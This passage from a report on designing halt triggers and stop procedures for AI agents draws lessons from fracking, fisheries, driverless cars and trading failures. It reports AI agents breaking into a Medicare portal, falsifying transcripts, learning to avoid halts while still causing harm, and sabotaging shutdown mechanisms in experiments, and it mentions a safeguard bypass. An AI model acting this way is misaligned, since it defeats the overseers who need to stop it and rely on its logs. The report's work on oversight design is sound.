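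The regulator suspended fracking at the site, then asked Cuadrilla for extensive data to judge whether the plan's assumptions still held (Oil and Gas Authority, *Hydraulic fracturing operations remain suspended*). The government imposed a moratorium on fracking in England that November, lifted it in September 2022 and restored it a month later.

### How low to set the red light

Pressure underground remains for a while after the pumps stop. *Post-injection normal closure of fractures as a mechanism for induced seismicity* (2017) uses simulations to examine one reason. Fluid forces fractures open during pumping. When the pressure drops, the fractures close, which can push fluid outward into rock that had been stable.

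*Autonomous decision-making against induced seismicity in deep fluid injections* (2018) includes a simple model of how tremors die away. While the pumps run, the rate of tremors is proportional to the rate of pumping. After they stop, the rate is

R × e^(−t/τ)

Here R is the rate of tremors when the pumps stop, t is the time since then, and τ sets how slowly the tremors fade. The model predicts R × τ more tremors in total after the halt. If tremors of 0.5 or above are arriving at two a day and τ is a day and a half, three more will follow on average.

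Most of the tremors after a halt will be small. By a common rule of thumb, tremors become ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. The expected number of tremors of magnitude 2.9 or above is then 3 × 10^(−2.4), or about 0.012, so a single halt leaves roughly a 1.2% chance of one. If a company pauses and resumes eight times, the chance of at least one such tremor rises to about 9%.

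By the same calculation, if every halt were followed by about three more tremors at or above the red light, the company would have to set the red light about 3.5 units below magnitude 2.9, at −0.6, to keep the chance of a magnitude 2.9 tremor to 1 in 1,000 per halt. Sensitive instruments can detect tremors that small, but stopping for them would interrupt the work constantly.

This calculation assumes that stopping helps. *Numerical simulations of seismo-acoustic nuisance patterns from an induced M1.8 earthquake* (2022) points out that traffic light systems depend on a belief that a prompt response can prevent larger tremors. It adds that the thresholds can appear ad hoc. If a large fault is already close to slipping, a halt may come too late whatever the threshold. *Validating induced seismicity forecast models* (2016) gives the example of a geothermal project in Basel, Switzerland, where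 early tremors suggested that people would soon feel stronger ones, but the traffic light system failed to anticipate them. The paper recommends replacing fixed thresholds with forecasts that engineers update during pumping.

The right threshold also depends on who lives nearby. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that Oklahoma's guidelines required companies to take action at magnitude 2.0 and to pause for six hours at 2.5, two units above the British limit. The Alberta Geological Survey has mapped where tremors of a given size would cause nuisance or damage, as a minimum reference for setting red-light thresholds. It publishes one version of the map for fracking and another for long-term injection because trailing tremors need to be treated differently in each case.

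### Turtle caps in Hawaii

Hawaii's shallow-set longline boats catch swordfish on long lines of baited hooks near the surface. The lines sometimes hook or entangle loggerhead and leatherback turtles, two species that US law protects. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Pacific Island Fisheries; Sea Turtle Limits in the Hawaii Shallow-Set Longline Fishery* (2020) explains why the agency has trouble measuring the effect on turtle populations. Scientists mostly count nests, so they see only females that come ashore to breed. The longest series of nest counts covered 17 years, which is shorter than a leatherback generation of about 22 years.

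The agency's model showed no discernible effect of the fishery on loggerheads. For leatherbacks, it projected that the effect would not become apparent until after 2060 and that the population would die out around 2110 instead of 2115. The agency called this difference inconsequential because it amounted to less than one nesting female. Critics argued that the model confirmed the fishery was speeding the leatherbacks' decline. Either way, a regulator would have to wait forty years to observe this harm.

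The agency instead counts interactions, meaning turtles that a boat hooks or entangles, whether or not they survive. An observer on deck can count those reliably, but nobody can tell whether a turtle released alive will die a week later. The agency assumed that up to 21 leatherback interactions a year would kill about three turtles, and it set the cap at 16. The fishery must close for the rest of the year if it reaches the cap.

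The fishery has closed early twice in recent years, for different reasons. In May 2018 it had recorded 33 of its 34 permitted loggerhead interactions, according to Samoa News' *Closure of Swordfish fishery underscores Sea Turtle management success* (2018), which carried a statement from the regional fishery council. But the National Marine Fisheries Service (2018) closed the fishery to comply with a court order, after an appeals court found that the agency had no adequate basis for concluding that the fishery did not jeopardise loggerheads. The case ended in a settlement, and the limit fell to 17. The boats reached the new limit by 19 March 2019 and the fishery closed again, according to Environment Hawai‘i's *Swordfish Fishery Closes Early Again After Hitting Loggerhead Catch Limit* (2019).

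In 2020 the agency removed the loggerhead cap, because it judged the cap unnecessary for the species' conservation at that time, and lowered the leatherback cap from 26. It also added limits for each trip. A boat that hooks or entangles two leatherbacks or five loggerheads must stop fishing, return to port and wait five days before setting shallow lines again. Including travel, the boat is away from the fishing grounds for at least seven to ten days, and the conditions that brought turtles to the hooks may pass in that time. If the boat reaches the limit for the same species again, its shallow-set season ends.

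The trip limits are meant to address problems earlier than a fleet-wide cap would. In 2018, 16% of trips accounted for 58% of loggerhead turtle interactions. In the agency's simulations, a limit of five per trip would have reduced that year's total by 30%, even if crews had made no extra effort to avoid turtles. The limit also gives captains a reason to move elsewhere after the fourth loggerhead, because having to return early can turn a profitable trip into a loss.

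As of July 2026, the eCFR keeps the leatherback cap of 16 and both trip limits. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council, which recommends rules to the agency, proposes in *Modernizing Fisheries Management* (2025) to end closures under the leatherback cap and reduce the penalties for reaching a trip limit. According to Samoa News' *WestPac advances sea turtle actions*, the council plans a final decision in March 2027, after studying the economic cost of trip limits and whether crew training has improved the condition of released turtles. If more turtles survive release, each interaction represents less harm, and the same cap becomes stricter than intended.

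### Two limits for Alaskan salmon

Pollock boats in the Bering Sea accidentally catch Chinook salmon. Since 2011, US rules have set a hard cap on this catch and a lower performance standard. The cap is 60,000 salmon a year for boats in approved industry schemes to avoid salmon, and each sector of the fleet must stop fishing when it reaches its share. The performance standard is 47,591. A sector may exceed its share of the standard without stopping, but if it does so in three of any seven consecutive years, its cap falls permanently to that share. Since 2016, the cap has dropped to 45,000 and the standard to 33,318 after years when few Chinook return to western Alaska's rivers.

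The lower standard penalises a fleet that repeatedly comes close to its cap, without closing the fishery over one bad year. A similar rule could apply to an AI agent. The manufacturer's payments agent might halt at $45,000 in unreconciled payments, but if the total passed $35,000 in three of any seven months, its halt trigger would permanently drop to $35,000. The company would have a reason to fix slow bookkeeping before it caused a halt.

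### When only some boats carry observers

Observers travel on every shallow-set trip and report each turtle by satellite phone. For Hawaii's deep-set boats, which mainly catch tuna, NOAA Fisheries' *2026 Observer Coverage Rate for the Hawai‘i Deep-Set Longline Fishery* (2025) sets observer coverage at only 7% for 2026, while the agency invests in electronic monitoring.

When observers cover only part of a fishery, the regulator has to estimate the total harm. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2019) explained in a letter to permit holders how it did this for false killer whales, a species of dolphin. The limit was 9.3 deaths or serious injuries a year. Observers covered 20% of the fishery, so the agency counted each case they saw as about five. It would close an area near Hawaii after the second observed case, because two cases implied a total of about ten, which was over the limit.

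A trigger of two is easily wrong. If each case has the same independent chance of being on an observed trip, the probabilities are:

| Coverage | Observed cases that close the area | Chance of closure if 5 whales are killed or badly hurt | Chance of no closure if 15 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 2 | 26% | 17% |
| 7% | 1 | 30% | 34% |

The last row applies the 2019 method to the 2026 coverage rate. Each observed case would stand for about 14 cases, so just one observed case would put the estimate over the limit. Reducing coverage makes both false halts and missed halts more likely, and moving the trigger can reduce one only by increasing the other.

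The table also assumes that crews behave the same way whether or not an observer is watching. If they take more care on observed trips, the estimate will be too low at any coverage below 100%.

Another Hawaiian rule sets a tighter limit when no observer is aboard. Deep-set boats may keep any number of swordfish on a trip with an observer. Without one, they may keep 25 if they use only circle hooks and 10 if they use any other type. A regulator could similarly let AI agents make larger payments when an outside party records every request, and only small ones when nobody does.

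### Choosing a proxy for an AI agent

These cases suggest four conditions for stopping on a proxy: the proxy must change before the harm occurs, someone must have tested its link to the harm, someone independent must record it, and the trigger must account for harm already under way. Refused access attempts, dealings with new counterparties and unusual volumes of data are three proxies for harm by agents, and each meets some of these conditions better than others.

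Refused attempts often come before the harm. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Software can also detect a new counterparty before the harm if it checks the payee before sending money. But a new counterparty is a nearly useless proxy for an agent that researches topics online, because almost every website it visits may be new. The volume of data rises early only when an agent copies a lot of it. An email containing one supplier's bank details would not stand out, because it is smaller than most ordinary attachments.

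A company can test the link by planting fake problems in a copy of its systems. For example, the manufacturer could send its payments agent 20 forged invoices and see how many lead to a halt. If 18 do, the true share could still plausibly be as low as 72%, because 20 is a small sample. The result would also apply only to the kinds of forgery the testers invented.

The link between refused requests and harm can weaken after the test. If the developer trains the agent to avoid halts, it might learn to make fewer requests that the software refuses while doing just as much harm through permitted ones. The manufacturer should therefore repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model, using forgeries that the developer has not seen.

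An independent count is easier to get for payments than for most other actions. In Hawaii, a boat's trip limit depends on a count by government observers. An agent's own log is a poor substitute, since investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. The manufacturer's payment software can count refused requests without relying on the agent, but the manufacturer controls that software and might prefer a low count. Its bank could record new payees, and its cloud company could record how much data leaves, but neither would see requests that the manufacturer's software had already blocked.

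Software can easily record every request, so the manufacturer has little excuse for watching only a sample. If three refused requests should halt the agent, a reviewer who checks a random 7% of requests has about a 0.03% chance of seeing all three. Even complete company records can miss what happens on other people's systems. When an agent tries passwords on someone else's website, the website's owner may have the only independent record of the refusals and may not know whom to tell.

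Finally, the trigger must be low enough to allow for harm that continues after the halt, as with trailing tremors. The margin formula set the payments agent's trigger at $45,000. This allowed for the time needed to stop the agent, but not for payments already in the bank's overnight queue, which are counted only once they are sent. If up to $6,000 could be in the queue and nobody could cancel it, the trigger would have to fall to $39,000.

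The trigger has to be stricter for copied data, because stopping the agent does not bring back what it has already sent. If the company could tolerate losing ten suppliers' records, and the agent could send two a second and took three seconds to halt, the trigger would have to be four records, because six more could be sent before the agent stopped. An agent that often sends five records at once to the company's accounts department would then halt during ordinary work. The company could raise the trigger to seven by limiting the agent to one record a second.

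## What a halt must achieve, and who may order it

A trigger determines when an agent should stop, but somebody or something still has to stop it, and a badly executed stop can do harm itself. Perez treats stopping as a process that lawmakers have to design, and asks four questions about it:

- What can anyone technically stop, and how quickly?
- Who may stop it?
- What evidence justifies a stop?
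- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

Companies can easily overlook the question of whose reports can lead to a halt. A supplier who calls about strange emails from the manufacturer's payments agent may know more about the fault than anyone at the company, but the call can't stop the agent if only a report from the IT department can lead to a halt.

### An escalator, a chemical plant and a railway

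An escalator is the simplest case because anyone nearby can see the danger and press the stop button, but a sudden stop can injure riders. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. Boston's authority ran a campaign about the buttons after a person trapped in an escalator at one of its stations died in early 2026. When the same escalator trapped another person that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

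In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The running process keeps heat and pressure under control, so trained staff have to shut it down in a set order. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Trained staff can still misread the evidence. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, staff blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar build-up of water in the pipes. The cause was toxic gas, which killed four workers.

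On a railway, a stopped train endangers the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, and to assume danger if there was no further signal. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who chooses where to stop. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so. They noticed little or no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

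The payments agent combines these difficulties. A clerk may see nothing wrong, stopping things in the wrong order may leave no way to cancel a payment, and other software may continue work the agent gave it.

### When the prescribed safe state does harm

Engineers usually decide in advance what state a machine should be in after it halts. For a driverless car, they call this state a minimal risk condition, and a common choice is stopped at the roadside.

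On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit the pedestrian, then dragged them underneath it for about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over makes sense after many collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car.

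Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that new software would keep them stationary in similar cases. This solves the problem only if the software can recognise those cases.

A stopped vehicle can also be dangerous. In July 2013 a railway worker parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Hand brakes and air brakes together held it. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters following railway instructions shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. According to Perez, regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train once it has stopped.

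A rule that prescribes a safe state should therefore also require a check that its assumptions hold, for example that the brakes will work without an engine. It should specify what happens if the system cannot check. After a car collides with a person, staying still and calling for help is probably the better default.

### What Cruise told the regulators

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. By then, the company and the department disagreed about what Cruise had disclosed.

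On 3 October, Reuters' *US agency, California gathering details of accident involving robot taxi and pedestrian* (2023) reported Cruise's explanation that its taxi had been unable to stop in time. Cruise also briefed officials that day, and later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate those briefings. Cruise states in its summary of the findings that staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but that they did not mention the dragging aloud. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, the law firm found that transmission problems had made it difficult or impossible for regulators to see that part of the video. It also found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them.

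The investigation was not fully independent. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the firm's report left out GM's internal discussions. A second regulator, California's Public Utilities Commission, also used the report when one of its judges ordered Cruise to attach it to a proposed settlement (Cruise, 2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident and agreed to pay $500,000.

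The state had the authority to stop Cruise's cars but depended on the company for evidence. If regulators had received the car's recordings directly, they would not have needed Cruise to point out the dragging. They would depend on an AI agent's operator in the same way if only the operator could read the agent's logs.

### A safe state for the payments agent

Suppose the payments agent makes its third request to pay an unverified account at 4 p.m. The payment software refuses the request and blocks further payments. Some of the agent's earlier work still needs attention:

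- **Queued payments:** Two transfers of $3,000 are waiting in the bank's overnight queue.
- **Delegated tasks:** A second agent is emailing suppliers because the first one asked it to.
- **Live credentials:** The agent's logins to the mailbox and accounts system still work.
- **Logs:** The records of what the agent read and requested are on a server that staff may be about to switch off.

If staff immediately revoked the only bank login, they might lose the quickest way to cancel the transfers. If they cut the power first, they might destroy the logs. A workable order would be:

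1. Software blocks the agent's payments and outgoing emails.
2. It copies the logs to storage that the agent cannot alter.
3. A clerk uses a separate login to hold the queued transfers.
4. Staff cancel the delegated tasks and anything the agent has scheduled.
5. They revoke the agent's logins.
6. They check the bank's and email host's records to confirm that all activity has stopped.

This sequence assumes that only the agent has the logins. If staff suspect that a thief has copied them, they should revoke the logins first and then call the bank about the transfers.

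Perez lists six places where somebody could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, so the manufacturer cannot carry out every halt itself. A halt at one place may also leave work running at another. For example, if the developer stops the model from answering, the agent's program may still carry out requests it has already received. None of these halts can recall an email the agent has already sent.

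For this reason, Perez proposes a delay before certain actions become final, so that somebody can intervene. A bank might hold a transfer before settling it, or a company might keep deleted files recoverable for a time. If the manufacturer could cancel any payment for 30 minutes, it could cancel whatever the agent requested during the five minutes needed to detect a problem and stop the agent. The trigger for unreconciled payments could then rise from $45,000 to $47,000. But every honest supplier would wait an extra 30 minutes.

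### Full stops and partial stops

A partial halt is sometimes enough. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or access to tools. A company could also let the agent keep proposing actions but require a person to approve each one.

| Response | What the payments agent can still do | When it is suitable | Main weakness |
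|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Nothing | The cause may affect all its actions | All suppliers wait |
| Fewer permissions | Read invoices and match them to orders, but not pay or send emails | The fault seems limited to certain actions | The fault may also affect the permitted work |
| Pause for approval | Anything that a person approves | Staff can recognise a bad request | Staff may approve too readily |

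Approving payments could occupy a clerk full time. At 5,000 payments a month, the agent makes about 240 each working day, and checking them for two minutes each would take eight hours.

A full stop can later become a partial one. Once staff have found the cause of the three refused requests, they could let the agent read invoices again while they correct the rest. Regulators also use partial stops. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, the cars stayed on the road and received a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions on Autosteer, Tesla's steering feature.

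### Automatic halts and human decisions

The trigger must be lower if the agent keeps running while a person decides whether to halt it. The $45,000 trigger allows five minutes to detect a problem and stop the agent, while it sends up to $400 a minute. If a clerk needed another 20 minutes to decide, the trigger would have to be $50,000 − ($400 × 25) − $3,000 = $37,000. If nobody was on duty for eight hours overnight, the agent could send $192,000, so no trigger could keep the total under the $50,000 ceiling.

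People also fail to act even when they have enough time and clear instructions. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach, but Perez cites research showing that they do so only about 3% of the time. A clerk faces similar pressure to carry on, since they would have to explain the late payments if they halted the payments agent by mistake, but might never hear about the harm if they waited.

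However, an automatic halt cannot account for facts its designers left out. Cruise's car pulled over automatically, and a person watching its cameras might have kept it still. Attackers can also exploit a predictable trigger. For example, they could disrupt the manufacturer by sending three forged invoices every morning. Orders from people can be abused too. Perez describes a stranger who took control of an agent just by changing his display name to match the owner's. The agent obeyed his orders to erase its files, hand over its administrative privileges and shut down.

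Neither kind of halt should depend on the agent's cooperation. Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiments Perez discusses, ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, and a benchmark with more realistic ones found a rate of about 16%. The manufacturer doesn't need to rely on either figure, because its payment software can refuse any request.

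A sensible division is to automate steps that are easy to reverse and leave the others to people. Software can hold all payments for an hour without doing much damage. A person should decide whether to cancel a supplier's payment permanently, report a suspected fraud or let the agent resume.

### What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database to study how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, and Perez set aside 80 of them to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400, using the database's summaries and news reports. For each incident, they recorded what had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure registered in advance, which included Perez's judgement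 of difficult cases. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80%. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76 of the 241 stops, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Only 32 were automatic technical stops.

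In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing:

| Type of harm | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
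| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The breakdown gives conflicting guidance for the payments agent. The agent would mostly do economic harm, and in cases of economic harm, authority was usually missing. But among systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. Most of those 30 were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so the study provides little evidence about agents that work in business systems.

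The large share of legal gaps also depends heavily on a coding rule, as Perez acknowledges. Perez classified harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because, in Perez's view, the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 incidents with a legal gap. If those incidents were counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%.

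The coding was also uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements, then reviewed 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five.

Like other incident databases, this one omits events that nobody reported, including halts that prevented harm, so the 80% figure does not measure how often halts fail across all AI systems.

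### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public, the US government ordered the company to cut off access by foreign nationals. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic provided to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

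The government pointed to a demonstrated way of bypassing the model's safeguards but did not publish a specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

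The government had used export controls, which govern who may receive a technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need checks to establish users' nationality. Such checks would have allowed a narrower stop, but would also require companies to collect more personal information.

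It is hard to judge from the public record whether the order was justified. Anthropic later trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass. This shows the weakness was real, but not that it was serious enough to justify withdrawing the models from everyone.

A mistaken stop can be expensive for customers. An article on the legal website Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy practice that uses an agent to take on new clients. The practice might manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks could be disastrous. The article also quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which exclude liability for such suspensions. If the manufacturer's payments agent had relied on Fable 5, staff would have had to make about 2,900 payments another way over the twelve weekdays before the model's worldwide return on 1 July. The article recommends arranging another AI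 provider, conventional software or a manual process in advance as a backup.

Courts can correct an excessive halt, but the correction does not always last. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as being as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department then withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Perez proposes that emergency orders against AI agents should state their reasons, identify the activity to be stopped, expire unless the authority renews them, and allow prompt review. They should also specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them.

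### When a halted system may restart

The Fable and Mythos suspension began without a published restart condition. The government eventually validated Anthropic's classifier, and access returned in stages. Aviation regulators have a more developed procedure. In March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, before anyone had established their cause. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The order had set no end date, and the aircraft's return depended on proof that the danger had been removed, not on completing the accident investigation. AI law has little of this kind. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of when a halted system may resume.

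For the payments agent, the head of finance could require staff to trace the three refused requests, fix the cause and repeat the test with forged invoices. The evidence should come from the bank, the email host and the suppliers, not from the agent. The agent could then return to service in stages, perhaps with a $500 limit on each payment for the first week.

An agent should be able to restart sooner after a false halt than after a justified one. If telephone calls confirm that three honest suppliers changed banks on the same morning, the agent should be able to resume that afternoon. Requiring a full investigation every time would encourage staff to disable the trigger. However, the restart should not be automatic after 24 hours, because a faulty agent would then return to work with the fault uncorrected.

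The manufacturer could let any clerk halt the agent but let only the head of finance restart it. If a clerk halts it by mistake, some payments are delayed for a few hours, whereas a mistaken restart could send money to a fraudster. The head of finance may also be under pressure to clear the backlog, so a second person who is not responsible for late payments should check the evidence before any restart.

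## How layered rules are enforced and evaded

Automated share trading closely parallels the work of AI agents because fast software acts in a market shared with thousands of strangers. Regulators in the US and Europe require trading firms to set limits in advance, and European firms must also be able to cancel all their orders at once. These rules let an inspector prove a breach without finding a victim, but firms and traders have ways to get around them.

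### Limits that the broker controls

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or for customers (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010).

The rule combines a management-based duty with perimeter rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker must maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its access. Those controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an inappropriate price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.

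The broker chooses the thresholds, but it must keep the financial limits under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot raise its own limit. It may delegate some legal checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but remains responsible for them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Under a similar rule for the payments agent, the manufacturer could choose the ceiling on unreconciled payments but would have to keep the setting where neither the agent nor its developer could change it.

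### Cancelling every order at once

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, covers algorithmic trading. The European Commission set out the detailed requirements in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel some and leave the rest.

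*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, allows a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, provided that one decision by the firm can withdraw everything immediately.

RTS 6 also contains a halt trigger. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the trading system must shut off automatically until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must plan how to manage the positions they still hold after a shutdown, because cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades.

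### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It lost more than $460 million after a software error on 1 August that year, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The error was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter had told Power Peg to stop sending orders once a customer had received all the shares requested.
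2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. It did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, from 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
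5. Customers' orders then switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. With no working counter, it kept trading after it had filled the orders.
6. Staff tried to fix the program while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion in shares it did not own.

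Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held these positions, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second ($6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds) and would have passed the limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw the account filling up, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, and its figures were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. At that steady rate, each minute staff spent looking for the cause added almost $150 million to the positions.

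### Proving a breach without measuring harm

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an outside consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

Harm to other traders would have been hard to measure. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. This gave some traders worse prices and others better ones. To calculate the damage, the SEC would have had to estimate what each trader would have paid on an ordinary morning.

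The SEC only had to show that controls were missing. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and no firm-wide limit that blocked orders automatically. An inspector could have confirmed both facts on any day from the software and the company's records. The SEC dated the breach from 14 July 2011, when the rule first applied, more than a year before the error.

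But nobody enforced the rule during that year. In its first review, Knight listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test data, and it fixed only that problem. The following March, its chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. The annual review and the personal signature both failed, though one case is not enough to tell how often they work elsewhere.

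The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's own trading loss, so the loss was probably the stronger deterrent. A company whose AI agent harms only outsiders has no such loss to fear, and few of those harms are traced, so the penalty for missing controls has to provide more of the deterrence.

A regulator could take the same approach with the payments agent and ask the manufacturer to demonstrate that its $50,000 ceiling blocks a payment. If the ceiling existed only in a policy document, the manufacturer would be in breach even if it had paid every supplier correctly.

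Weak controls are still a problem in European trading. A 2024 review, which followed a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, found that most firms had adopted pre-trade controls but ran them in different ways and not always robustly. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on that review. The non-binding briefing distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader, from hard blocks, which the trader must not be able to override.

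### When people rush ahead of a halt

A boundary can also make people act sooner. At the start of 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading across the whole market when prices move too far. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%.

The index fell 5% on 4 January, the first trading day, triggering a halt. According to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016), investors hurried to sell before a second halt could lock them in, and the index reached the 7% limit seven minutes after trading resumed. DW's *China shares trade suspended* reports that on 7 January the index reached the limit only one minute after trading resumed. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, says the market closed that day after only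 half an hour. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Lee and Shen (2016), in *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, quote its spokesman as saying that the negative effect "outweighed its positive effect."

Economists call this rush a magnet effect. The two days in January do not prove that the circuit breaker caused the rush, because prices might have fallen by 7% anyway. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker, as MIT Sloan explains. In the model, the circuit breaker made prices far more volatile as they approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely. Chen and colleagues report that market data support the model's predictions.

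*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that reached their own price ceilings during the market's collapse. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the circuit breaker's threshold.

The evidence on price limits for individual shares and contracts is mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwan and Korea. It also cites Arak and Cook, who found that Treasury bond futures prices tended to turn back near the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) likewise argues that limits can calm trading. The findings may differ because investors can often keep trading a share at its price limit, whereas China's circuit breaker stopped everyone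 from trading.

Regulators can reduce the incentive to rush by placing the thresholds further apart. China left only two percentage points between its first halt and closing for the day. The US thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%, according to World Finance's *China scraps its circuit breaker mechanism*, and only the last closes the market for the day. In March 2020 the US market fell 7% on four days but never reached 13%. This suggests that wider gaps help, but the two countries' markets differ in many other ways. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes basing the halt on how much prices are fluctuating instead of how far they have fallen. The evidence for that proposal is theoretical.

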